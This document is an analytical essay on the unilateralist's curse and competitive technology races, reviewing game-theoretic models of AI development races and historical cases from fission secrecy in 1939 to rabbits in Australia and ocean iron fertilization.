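Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, actors who care about the common good should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest that actors can do this by sharing their evidence and arguments, by adjusting their beliefs to allow for the curse, or by keeping their beliefs and letting the group decide what to do. They sum up the last approach as "comply in action, defy in thought." It lets people keep disagreeing, so the group keeps the independent judgements that make a vote accurate.

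Letting the group decide could mean following existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote among everyone able to take the step. Where no vote is possible, it could mean acting only if one believes a vote would pass. With five equal actors and V* = −1, a majority vote would approve the harmful step 3.1% of the time, whereas at least one actor would take it 57.8% of the time if each followed its own estimate. Imagining a vote is less reliable than holding one because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Deferring to national law can also recreate the curse among countries, since the most optimistic country is the most likely to permit the step.

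A vote among those able to act is hard to define when ability is a matter of degree. If voting requires a high level of ability, there may be only two or three voters, and they may all favor the step because actors who favored it were more likely to acquire the means. In the earlier example, three of twenty actors misjudged a harmful step and built the means to take it. Without new evidence, those three would approve it unanimously, while a vote among all twenty would reject it by seventeen to three. The chance that most of such a group of twenty would misjudge the step is only about 1 in 15,000. For dangerous steps that are expensive to prepare, this is a strong reason to include people who could have acquired the means but chose not to.

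Bostrom and colleagues consider an even wider electorate. If two of three capable actors favour a step that would affect millions of people, almost all of whom oppose it, it may seem wrong for the three to decide among themselves. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether to exclude a nation that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding it may be fair and may encourage others to comply, but if that nation is the most capable, the vote will have little effect without its consent. The strongest actor gives up the most by accepting a vote, since it could have acted anyway. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests bargaining with would-be unilateralists, for example by offering them something else they want.

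A simpler solution is to let the most able actor decide, but this can fail because ability is often related to enthusiasm for the step. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a deliberately silly version in which the tallest person able to take the step decides for everyone. Height is unrelated to enthusiasm, so this removes the group's bias towards action. In their model it works nearly as well as the calculated thresholds, though it doesn't protect against the tallest person's own mistakes. If only those who favour a step build the means to take it, and they learn nothing new afterwards, letting the most able of twenty decide means that a harmful step with V* = −1 goes ahead 96.8% of the time, compared with 15.9% if the tallest of the original twenty decided.

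Letting the best judge decide is easier to defend, but even that is not always better than voting. *The emergence of unshared consensus decisions in bottlenose dolphins* (2009), a study of how animals agree on when to travel, finds that a small advantage in knowledge can justify leaving the decision to one member if the group is poorly informed, but adds little if the group is well informed. Suppose one member of a group of five is right 65% of the time and the others 55%. A majority vote is right 63% of the time, slightly less often than the best member. If the members are instead right 85% and 75% of the time, the vote is right 92% of the time, more often than the best member.

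### Ellsberg and the case for acting alone

Many people admire those who act against the wishes of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of American involvement in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so a hypothetical vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have favoured publication. This is reasonable, but it lets a would-be leaker choose the electorate that suits him, and he can easily overestimate the public's support for publishing a document it has not seen.

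Another reply is that the silence of Ellsberg's colleagues was evidence against leaking only to the extent that they had honestly considered the public interest and would have leaked the papers if they had favored disclosure. Many of them had careers to protect, and some had worked on the policies that the papers discredited, so they might have stayed silent even if they thought disclosure would do no harm.

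Ellsberg was also less able to act alone than the story suggests, because he could copy the papers but needed others to make them public. According to UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?*, he first approached antiwar senators, who turned him down, and then went to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at *The New York Times*. He initially withheld a copy from Sheehan because he wanted the newspaper to commit to publishing documents as well as reports. Sheehan had promised not to copy the papers but secretly did, according to a 1971 legal memo obtained by The Intercept (2023). The newspaper began publishing them that June. Several people therefore had to decide in favour of publication, which gave some protection against one person's misjudgement, although Sheehan's secret copying weakened Ellsberg's control over the outcome.

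Bostrom and colleagues themselves accept that mavericks and dissidents often brought about what people now regard as progress, and that following the principle of conformity throughout history might not have made things better overall. They suggest that the dissidents' successes may be easier to remember than their failures. They also argue that people in the past were often too deferential to authority, so the curse may have done good by pushing them closer to the right amount of independent action. In modern science, where originality brings prizes and promotion, they think there may be little excess deference left for the curse to offset.

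Armstrong has a different explanation for why acting alone so often works out well. Institutions can make good use of biased individuals if somebody checks their work later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly send it on to the next stage of development, because later stages exist largely to catch such problems. Similarly, a society can benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

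This defence is convincing where mistakes are small or others can correct them in time, as in much of ordinary science and business. Armstrong himself says it is weakest for rare disasters, new technologies and poorly regulated fields. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, methods that scientists had developed for ordinary research problems. Unlike a harmful compound, which a drug company can abandon after a trial, a virus cannot be recalled once it has spread. The good record of mavericks is therefore weak evidence about irreversible steps, and an actor considering one has much more reason to seek a vote or an outside review first.

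## The view that rivalry, not misjudgement, makes weaker contenders go ahead

An actor can correctly judge that a step is dangerous and take it anyway. A government that knows a technology could cause a catastrophe may still rush to build it, because it expects a rival to build it first if it waits. Outside reviews and votes on the merits do little to prevent this, since they correct mistakes in judgement and nobody has made one.

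On this view, the danger in a technology race comes from the contenders' incentives. Unequal ability matters mainly through the capability gap, which is the strongest contender's lead over the next. A contender that is slightly behind can catch up by skimping on safety, and one slightly ahead may skimp to keep its lead. Most of the formal work on this concerns AI.

### How a close rival makes the leader less careful

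In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues give each of n teams a random capability c between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals.

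If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest always wins. How safely it wins depends on Δ, its lead over the second team:

s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is greater than e)

Suppose e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second team has no reason to cut. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4 and would prefer to do so. A leader that is 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety without being overtaken, while one that is only 0.1 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster.

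The strongest team therefore causes every disaster in this version of the model, and the second team adds to the danger only by being close behind. Making any actor less able lowers the risk in the weighted formula, which models honest error, but here a handicap that cuts the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 doubles the risk.

The table shows the risk of disaster when e is 1, which means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The figures are new calculations from the model's formulas.

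| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a higher µ makes skill matter more relative to skimping on precautions, which lowers the risk. Extra teams usually raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the top two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result from a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed.

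The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then skimp the most on safety, because they seldom win and so lose little by being careless. With five teams, the winner is unlikely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about them can only weigh the average benefit of skimping on safety, but one that sees a rival just behind it knows that skimping could decide the race. Actors can usually weaken the unilateralist's curse by sharing what they think of the step, but the racing teams learn instead how close their rivals are to taking it.

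### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a weaker team that knows everyone's capability never wins. A weaker contender with the same knowledge can win in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two states competing to build superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

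A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. W is the size of the winner's advantage. C can exceed 1, so a state may consider a catastrophe far worse than losing the race. If both states choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the capability gap and σ measures technological uncertainty. Racing is worth as much as an extra 0.15 of capability. With s = 0.85 for a state that races, and B = (1 − s)/σ, the appendix gives the lowest C at which the leader will pause:

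if the laggard pauses: C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

if the laggard races: C = sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The laggard's thresholds use P in place of 1 − P. The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). It shows the values of C that produce each of the four outcomes, using Roussel and colleagues' names for them.

| Lead Δ | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: leader pauses, laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
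|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Two equal states have the most to gain by racing, because each can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the other pauses. When one state has a lead of 0.2, racing while the laggard pauses raises its chance only from 88% to 97%. The laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. The leader therefore has little reason to accept the extra risk, while the laggard still has a strong one.

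Roussel and colleagues' thresholds only partly support their claim that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the states are neck and neck. A mutual race can persist over the widest range of C when the states are equal, but they could then also both pause if they trusted each other. Racing is the only stable outcome over a wider range of C at a lead of 0.1 than at parity. A laggard that would seldom win if it paused owes most of its wins to racing, so it takes a higher C to deter it.

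Subversion, in which the laggard races while the leader pauses, is the clearest case of a weaker contender going ahead because of rivalry. At a lead of 0.2, the laggard wins 38% of the time, which gives a 5.7% risk of catastrophe, all of it from the laggard. If both raced, the risk would be 15%, so the leader's pause lowers the risk even though the laggard exploits it. A longer lead hardly reduces the laggard's temptation to race, but it does reduce the danger, so how far laggards actually trail matters as much as what they want. At a lead of 0.5, the laggard would still race if C were below about 4.1, but it would win only 3% of the time and the risk of catastrophe would be 0.4%.

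These results depend on the assumption, also made in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that each point of safety a contender gives up adds a fixed amount of speed. If careless work produced mostly failures and delays, the laggard would have much less reason to race. Less certainty about who will win also discourages racing. When σ is 0.2, two equal states stop racing once C exceeds 2.2, compared with 8.9 in the table.

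Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that a leader may pause while a follower races, but in their model this can be harmless. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A follower can therefore race to catch up without adding risk, after which both firms can advance at the speed of safety research. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk instead comes from whichever state wins carelessly. That assumption fits a laggard that skips tests the leader would have run, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's fits a danger that depends on how powerful the technology is, whoever has it.

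Restraint is still fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, just below the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. Slowing down is more profitable only if the rival will slow down too once it has caught up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble restraining each other when they can hide their progress, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This qualifies the idea that teams are safer when they know less about each other. Ignorance helps when teams choose once and simultaneously, but contenders who can respond to each other over time need to see each other's progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a lead also helps, because the leader has time to respond while the follower closes the gap.

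### How people behave when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people in a race behave this way. Pairs of participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a participant's chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

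Participants made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Their opponent's behaviour mattered more. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, a participant's odds of doing the same were about 80% higher. Participants who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead.

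The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their preregistered predictions failed. In their fullest analysis, when both participants had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it did not hold for participants who had just chosen unsafe development. The setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when a catastrophe would hit everyone.

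### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

One might expect a large enough shared catastrophe to stop any race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. Two players decide when to deploy a system worth V to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. In a winner-takes-all race, the payoffs are:

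deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player or its rival deploys first, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two. A player prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. In the range between these thresholds, which Tan calls the "suicide region", players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

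Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. A player will deploy once V exceeds 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile only above 37.5. At V = 20, deploying first is worth −14 and following is worth −20, so the player deploys at a loss. If D rises to 1,000, deployment is worthwhile only when V exceeds 262.5, but players still deploy once it exceeds 12.5.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on what happens if a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys, just as unsafely. In a nuclear standoff, as Tan notes, waiting can preserve peace, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q if the player waits, and that otherwise nobody does. The player's threshold becomes:

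V = (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

This new extension gives Tan's result when q = 1, but when q = 0.5 the threshold in the example doubles to 25 and D matters again. A capability gap affects q directly, because a rival that is far behind cannot deploy soon. Tan similarly accepts that a leader who could reliably confirm that its rival was years away could return to weighing costs and benefits. But a laggard that learned the leader was close could panic and deploy early.

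Tan models two players but expects the result to hold for more, since the catastrophe cancels between any pair. More players would strengthen the result. If each rival has a 20% chance of deploying when the player waits, the threshold is 32.5 with one rival and 15.2 with ten. More contenders increase the danger, as in the unilateralist's curse, but here they do so because each one correctly expects somebody else to go ahead.

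If the payoffs cause the problem, a remedy has to change them. A penalty that only the deploying player bears does not cancel out, so it raises the threshold for deploying. Sharing the prize also raises the threshold, because it makes losing less bad. Neither remedy would require players to judge the technology more accurately. Threats of sabotage would also change the payoffs.

### Whether trust in one's own safety is a unilateralist's curse

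Tan then lets each player believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. Being first now has an added attraction, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (π_self − π_rival)

In the example, suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. Its premium is 5, which halves its threshold from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 200, the threshold falls to zero. The players who fear catastrophe most can therefore be the quickest to deploy. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of AI leaders, such as Elon Musk, who has presented his company xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy competitors. These statements are weak evidence about motives, since a company racing for money would have good reason to say the same.

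Tan calls this result the unilateralist's curse, but it works differently from the problem Bostrom and colleagues described. A player with a saviour premium need not overestimate the value of deploying, and may even think the world would be better off if nobody deployed. It goes ahead to stop a rival it considers worse from deploying, and it may be right about that rival. If its system is in fact safer and the rival is about to deploy, going first lowers the risk of catastrophe.

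The two problems also respond differently to the same changes. If every rival credibly promised never to deploy, the saviour premium would vanish, but an actor that overestimated the step's value would still take the step. Greater harm makes honest error rarer in the original model but increases the premium. An actor under the curse has reason to take a rival's restraint as a warning, while Tan's player worries that the rival is eager to deploy.

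The label is partly justified when both players think they are the safer one, because at least one of them must be wrong. If many developers compared themselves with their rivals, the one that most overestimated its relative safety would be the most willing to pre-empt the rest. This would be a real unilateralist's curse, caused by errors about relative safety. Tan's formula includes a player's belief that it is safer, but not errors in that belief or the number of developers. It therefore shows why the belief is dangerous, but not that anyone is likely to hold it mistakenly.

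### Mistakes inside a race

The racing models mostly assume that contenders understand their situation. Real contenders have to estimate how dangerous the technology is and what their rivals will do, so rivalry and misjudgement can reinforce each other.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Katzke and Futerman think states could avoid this outcome by verifying each other's restraint, because each would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

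Either percentage could be wrong. If the true chance that China would build is 5%, the United States has doubled the danger by going first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suspect an error of this kind. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also warn that China may start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

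A contender that wrongly concludes the others are racing may start to race itself, which gives the others a real rival to fear. Its mistaken belief can therefore come true, whereas an error about the value of a step cannot make itself true. Suppose each of five contenders has a 15.9% chance of making this mistake about the others. The chance that at least one does is 57.8%, as in the original model of the curse.

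Misjudging the danger itself can have a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues treat C, the cost of a catastrophe, as known and leave differing beliefs for later work, but their thresholds can be applied to this case. Suppose C is 5, and each state has a 15.9% chance of wrongly believing it is only 1. Suppose also that the states can see each other's choices, and that both pause if neither has made this mistake.

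If the states are equal, either one's mistake starts a race, and the other then joins in even if it understands the danger perfectly. Such races happen 29.2% of the time and create a 4.4% risk of catastrophe. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, it has no reason to race against a pausing laggard even when it underestimates the danger, so only the laggard's mistake can start a race. A leader that judges the danger correctly can also pause and still usually win. For both reasons, the risk falls to 1.1%.

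Both figures are well below the 15% that results if two equal states understand the danger but do not trust each other to pause, so rivalry is the larger problem in this example. If the states could reliably check on each other, mistakes about the danger would become the main remaining cause of a race.

Rendall and colleagues mention the unilateralist's curse in this connection because even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe. A race makes this worse by favouring teams that overestimate their safety. Suppose several equally capable teams all aim for a 10% risk of disaster and none cuts corners on purpose. Each misjudges how much safety its precautions provide, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The team with the fewest real precautions moves fastest and wins. The average risk is then 12.8% with two teams and 15.8%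 with five. If one of two teams has a lead of 0.2 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, it almost always wins regardless of the errors, so the average risk returns to about 10%.

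## Historical cases: who was able to act, and who did

The views described so far lead to different expectations about who takes a dangerous step. If a few highly capable actors account for most of the risk, the one who acts should usually be among the most capable. If judgement matters more than capability, the one who acts should be unusually careless or optimistic. If many actors are about equally capable and equally fallible, it could be any of them.

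Six historical cases give a rough check on these expectations. In five, somebody went ahead, and in the sixth, a group of scientists held back together. The stakes range from a plague of rabbits to the atomic bomb. For each case, this section covers who could have acted, how unequal their capabilities were, who did act, what their peers thought, whether they meant to serve the common good, and what followed.

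### Nuclear fission in 1939

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what the physicists who could test this did next.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared an atomic bomb for years. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Now he wanted to keep the neutron measurements from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means we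 may die of it. Both Fermi and Szilard thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by preparing for it.

The measurement required ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. According to Weart, only Fermi's group at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris were attempting it, though Fermi and Joliot's team both thought every nuclear physics laboratory was working on the problem. Both groups had found the neutrons by mid-March. When Szilard and Edward Teller pressed for secrecy, Fermi said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He complied without changing his mind, as the principle of conformity recommends, so Columbia asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back its papers, but Joliot's team had just published its own result.

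Szilard and his friends still hoped to keep the next result secret: the number of neutrons released per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. They won over leading physicists in Britain, a group in Washington and the editor of *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr doubted that either the bomb or the secrecy would work, but went along. Joliot's team refused and published the result in April.

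The French had several reasons for publishing. They thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power for industry was much closer. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. They doubted that the plan would keep the results from Germany, and they could hardly believe that every laboratory would honour a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If somebody else published first, they might lose the credit and then the funding. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had found the same result before them.

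Joliot's team was as capable as any other and not careless, since its members discussed the request at length. They based their decision partly on their judgement of the danger and partly on a fear of being overtaken. The case also shows that overestimating the number of actors can make an actor either more or less cautious. In the models of careful actors, having many peers who have held back is a reason for caution. Joliot's team, like Fermi, believed they had many competitors and concluded that somebody would soon publish anyway.

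The French paper estimated that each split released between three and four neutrons. Columbia, which had estimated about two, then gave up on secrecy and released its papers too. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French had overstated how easily a chain reaction could sustain itself. Their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, German scientists wrote to their education ministry and war office, and Soviet physicists may have approached their authorities for the same reason. Weart concludes that the paper triggered official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

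A little over a year later, the same community did keep its secrets. Szilard withheld a paper of his own, and Columbia withheld a measurement that Fermi wanted to publish. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and committed themselves to a material they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The German army was then overrunning France, which made it much harder to mistake the harm from publication for a benefit. As under Szilard's plan of 1939, authors could still show they had been first, because Breit expected to publish their papers eventually with the original dates.

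One important clue still got out that month because two physicists at Berkeley had not noticed its connection with fission. The original model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every actor knows there is a decision to make.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, also saw the neutrons in early 1939 and thought of a bomb that February. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he also worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. According to CERN Courier, he confided in a colleague in Warsaw in August 1939 and then in James Chadwick, a leading physicist in Liverpool. He began experiments in Liverpool after the war broke out.

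Bostrom and colleagues write that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project. This overstates his role, since Thomson had decided to warn the government months earlier. Rotblat's silence that summer also kept little secret, because the French had already published. When he did act, he reasoned more like a competitor in a race than a mistaken altruist. He wanted Britain to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. He left the American bomb project at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its own.

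### The H-bomb article of 1979

Forty years later *The Progressive*, a small American political magazine, prepared to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of the curse. They write that four governments are thought to have known the secret, and that each had decided not to reveal it. Judge Warren (1979), who heard the US government's request to stop publication in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, counted five countries with the bomb.

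The weapons scientists and officials who already knew the secret were best able to reveal it, but the law and their careers gave them strong reasons to keep quiet whatever they thought. The person who tried, Morland, was much less able to do so. Unlike Ellsberg, who leaked documents he had access to as an insider, Morland said he had worked entirely from public sources, so he had to know which facts mattered and guess correctly where they ran out.

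He and his editor had public-spirited motives, believing that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Many of their peers disagreed. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged the magazine to consider the damage to nonproliferation efforts, and Warren noted that much of the press feared the case itself would damage press freedom. The magazine had sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, so it did not act in secret. But it refused to cut the technical passages, which Warren saw no reason to think the public needed for an informed debate.

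Warren granted the injunction mainly because wrongly silencing the magazine would be a much smaller mistake than wrongly allowing publication. The first would infringe a cherished right, but the second could help bring about a nuclear war. A careful actor facing a possible catastrophe should weigh the possible mistakes in the same way.

The injunction delayed the article but did not keep the information secret. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, the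 government dropped its case one day after a Wisconsin newspaper published a classified letter in full. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article that November.

Blocking one actor had drawn in several more. The government could take one magazine to court, but not everyone who had access to a library and objected to censorship. It is unclear whether publication did any harm. India said in 1998 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, but there is no public evidence that the article helped India or any other country.

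### The gap between revealing and building

Both nuclear cases involve people who could disclose something they could not have built on their own. Rotblat recalled that his group in Liverpool found a bomb feasible but saw that it needed "an enormous industrial effort", which is why they joined the Americans. Warren likewise wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", because it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. He feared instead that the article would help a medium-sized nation avoid failed approaches and build one sooner.

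An actor therefore needs two ability values, one for revealing and one for building, and the number of people with a high value may differ enormously between the two. Suppose a hundred people know a dangerous secret about a weapon, any of them could publish it, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 86.7%. The curse is then almost at full strength for disclosure, even if only five states could build the weapon.

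The disclosure does the most harm when many readers lack only the information, and little when they also lack everything else they would need. Editors can also reduce the number of people who are able to publish. In 1939 nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of the editor of *Physical Review*. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in biology, where a group of journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information open to misuse. Such screening works only while authors have to go through those editors, and it would not have covered *The Progressive*, which was not a physics journal.

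In biology, written information also leaves out much of what a builder has to know. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, stress the importance of this tacit knowledge. Some of it could be written down but has not been. Some is physical skill that a novice learns through trial and error or beside an expert, and some exists only in a team whose members have different training. Their paper cites studies of student teams in an annual competition to engineer biological systems. Even with guidance from senior scientists, the students repeated many failed experiments, and one team divided into specialists because there was no time to teach everyone the basics. This is good evidence that instructions alone were not enough a decade ago, though it comes from students, not determined attackers.

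Two attacks support the point about ability, although neither is a case of the curse. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo acted from malice. It had thousands of members, trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. In 1995 it used a chemical weapon instead and killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway. The anthrax letters sent through the American post in 2001 killed five people. Whatever the sender's motive, well-meaning people would not have disagreed about whether to post them. The FBI concluded that one scientist at an army biodefence laboratory was responsible, but he died before any trial, and an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

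If the FBI was right, one insider did what a rich organisation of outsiders could not. This fits the argument about hardest steps if access to an experienced laboratory counts as a form of power, alongside money and manpower. Two attacks with different aims are weak evidence for any more precise conclusion.

### Rabbits in Australia

Bostrom and colleagues treat the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one of the clearer cases of unilateral action ending badly. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Victoria, imported rabbits from England to hunt on his estate. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would remind him of home. Many other settlers could have imported rabbits too.

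*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) cites records of more than 90 rabbit importations into mainland Australia before Austin's, starting with five domestic rabbits in 1788. At least 30% were reported as releases into the wild. The animals either died out or stayed where they were. Austin's 24 rabbits landed at Christmas 1859, and by 1865 he reported having killed 20,000 on his estate. Their descendants spread at about 100 kilometres a year, and rabbits now cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million annually.

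To find out which release was responsible, Alves and colleagues compared genetic material from 187 rabbits, including animals from Australia, New Zealand, Britain and France and from domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group that extended across thousands of kilometres. The group's genetic diversity fell with distance from Austin's estate, which is consistent with a spread from there, and its closest British relatives lived near his family's home in south-west England. Of the other five, four from Sydney descended mostly from domestic animals, and one from a nearby park came from a separate British introduction. An earlier study had argued for several origins, but studies of that kind had not sampled the ancestral European and domestic populations, according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australia rabbit plague puzzle*.

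The likely difference was that Austin's rabbits were partly wild. His brother had sent animals caught in the countryside, while earlier importers had mostly brought tame ones with floppy ears and fancy coats. Sheep farming and the killing of predators had also made the land more suitable for rabbits, but if that were the only cause, several local populations should have spread at the same time. Alves and colleagues accept that finer sampling would probably reveal more local populations with separate origins.

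Almost any settler who could pay for shipping could import rabbits, but few had the means to start an invasion, and nobody knew which settlers did. Austin differed from the dozens of people who had imported rabbits before him in the rabbits he could get, not in his optimism. The case therefore fits the weighted formula, in which harm depends on ability as well as misjudgement, better than an explanation based on one person's excessive optimism. The settlers' misjudgements were also far from independent, because they were based on the same experience of harmless rabbits.

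That experience was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. Suppose there had been 27 harmless releases (30% of 90). Even if all releases had been alike, an observer could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a chance of invasion above about 10% per release. But the releases were not alike, and a long run of failures by weak actors is little evidence of what will happen when a stronger one tries.

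### Iron in the Pacific

In July 2012 a fishing vessel put about 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust into the ocean off western Canada. The iron fed a bloom of plankton, which the organisers hoped would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide. The project cost $2.5 million, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by *Physics Today* (2012), so many companies, charities and wealthy people could have afforded it. Oceanographers could also have done it, since they had already run about a dozen smaller experiments.

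Russ George, a Californian businessman, was behind the iron fertilization experiment, working with a company owned by Old Massett, a Haida village. Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?* presents the project as a flawed but real effort to bring back the fish. The village also expected to recover its money by selling carbon credits, according to Felder in *Beware the rogue geoengineer*. Marine scientists condemned the experiment as unscientific and irresponsible, and said it probably broke international agreements.

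Old Massett had voted to pay for the project. This was formally a group decision, which the principle of conformity favours, but the voters stood to gain, and neighbouring countries and other users of the ocean had no say. Oceanographers would almost certainly have voted against the project.

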